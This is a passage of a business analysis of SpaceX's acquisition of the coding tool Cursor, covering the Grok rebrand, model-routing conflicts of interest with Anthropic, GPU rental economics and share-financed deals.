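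Professional developers knew Cursor far better than Grok as a coding product, so replacing the Cursor name with Grok puts Grok in front of people who had never chosen it. But SpaceX gives up a name that developers trusted. If it assigned part of the purchase price to the Cursor brand, it may also have to write that part off sooner.

The rename alone doesn't show that SpaceX restricted other companies' models. Musk had said in October that Grok Bot, another SpaceX product, would use Claude Opus 5.5, so SpaceX was willing to put the Grok name on a product that ran partly on Claude. His statement also suggests that Anthropic was still willing to supply SpaceX's products. But a chatbot that sometimes uses Claude threatens Anthropic much less than a coding product that competes directly with Claude Code.

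ABI Research expected the purchase to affect every company that supplied Cursor with compute. SpaceX has its own data centres, so it has little reason to keep paying outside providers for work it can do itself. It could move the training and daily running of Cursor's own models to Colossus without users noticing. It could not do the same with Claude or GPT, because their developers decide where those models run.

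It is almost impossible to tell from the third-quarter results whether customers stayed. SpaceX had no revenue from Cursor a year earlier, so everything Cursor sold after the merger counted as growth, even if Cursor was losing customers. Companies also often buy software on annual contracts, most of which would not have come up for renewal within 48 days. The rename came too late to affect the quarter.

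### When the owner competes with its suppliers

When a developer picks Claude in Cursor, SpaceX collects the subscription and pays Anthropic, a competitor, for the model. SpaceX would rather sell Grok, and it controls the default model, the order of the menu and the setting that chooses a model automatically. A small change to any of these could move a lot of work to Grok without removing Claude.

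Users can't easily tell whether Cursor's automatic setting chooses a model for their benefit or for SpaceX's. Sending a routine bug fix to Grok may save the customer money or help SpaceX, and often does both. Customers could check by giving the same tasks to several models, but most won't. Cursor had some of this conflict of interest before the merger, when it sold its own model, Composer, alongside Claude. The conflict is greater under SpaceX because the company has spent tens of billions of dollars on its own models and data centres.

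SpaceX's financial incentive to promote Grok is weaker than it appears, however, because SpaceX can rent out the GPUs Grok would use. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task costs $8 on Claude and that Grok can do it in one GPU-hour, which costs SpaceX $2 to provide.

| Situation | Gain from using Grok instead of Claude |
|---|---|
| The GPU would otherwise be idle | $6.00 |
| Anthropic would rent the GPU for $5.27 an hour | $2.73 |
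| Anthropic would rent it, and Grok needs two GPU-hours | −$2.54 |

In the last case, SpaceX would do better to buy Claude for its user and rent the GPUs to Anthropic. Grok might well need more time on difficult tasks, since it trailed Anthropic's models on independent coding tests in August. On easy tasks, Grok probably costs SpaceX less. Anthropic's margins are high, so Claude's price is likely to be well above the rent on a similar amount of GPU time. SpaceX therefore has most reason to steer users towards Grok for routine work and leave Claude available for the rest.

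When Anthropic sells Claude through Cursor, it earns revenue but improves a competitor's product. SpaceX can also see which models developers choose for which tasks and how often they keep the results, and could use this to decide where Grok needs work. Suppliers' standard terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, but a supplier would find it hard to tell whether SpaceX had complied.

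Anthropic had less freedom to restrict Cursor's access to Claude than it had with Windsurf in 2025, because it now needed SpaceX's GPUs. SpaceX also depended on Anthropic, which was paying it about $20 billion a year at the third-quarter rate and would pay about $37 billion a year once the December fee took effect. If Cursor spent 80 cents of each dollar of sales on outside models, it would pay its suppliers a total of about $3.2 billion a year. SpaceX would be foolish to endanger its largest source of AI revenue to save part of that sum.

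Google was in a similar position, as it competed with SpaceX in AI models and rented GPUs from it. OpenAI had no known compute contract with SpaceX, so it had less to lose by restricting Cursor's access to its models, but doing so would still lose it sales and might push developers towards Claude.

As more compute becomes available, Anthropic could secure enough long-term capacity to do without SpaceX's GPUs and treat Cursor simply as a competitor. SpaceX would then have more idle GPUs and a stronger reason to use Grok, so both companies would have less reason to cooperate.

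### SpaceX's next deals and the value of its shares

The deals SpaceX discussed in October had little to do with coding. It agreed to buy radio spectrum licences from the investment firm Grain Management to improve its mobile phone service indoors. Gerut cites a Wall Street Journal report that put the price at $8 billion. On the results call, Musk said a merger with Tesla would be a "good idea" and disclosed that the two boards had set up a special committee to study one. SpaceX was more cautious in its quarterly report, listing "whether and when any discussions will continue" among the uncertainties.

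A merger with Tesla would be far larger than the Cursor purchase. Like SpaceX's purchase of xAI, it would combine two companies run by Musk. A special committee for such a deal normally consists of directors who can judge the price independently of the person who runs both companies.

SpaceX had good reason to keep paying for large companies in shares. It held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, not counting marketable securities. That was less than the price of Cursor and less than eight months of capital spending at the third-quarter rate. The AI division alone invested $16.4 billion in the quarter, more than twice its revenue.

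The value of those shares changed a lot within a few months. They closed at $125.33 on 4 August, then fell more than 8% in late trading after SpaceX reported its second-quarter results. At about $115 a share, SpaceX would have needed about 520 million shares and awards to pay $60 billion for Cursor. SpaceX's closing filing implies a total of 420 to 465 million shares and awards, so the price evidently recovered within days.

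The shares had risen further by October. On 19 October, Musk said he planned to give a SpaceX share to every child in America. Gerut valued the gift at $10.5 billion for about 72 million children, which implies a share price of about $146. SpaceX released its third-quarter results the next day, and the shares gained more than 8% in late trading, to roughly $157. At that price, another purchase the size of Cursor would take about 382 million shares, or 2.8% of the company.

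A general fall in AI shares would make such a purchase more expensive. If SpaceX's share price fell by a quarter, from $157 to about $118, the same $60 billion would take about 510 million shares, or 3.7% of the company. This would matter less if the companies SpaceX wanted to buy also became cheaper, but private companies' valuations can take months to follow the stock market. Cognition's valuation rose from $48 billion to $78 billion between September and December.
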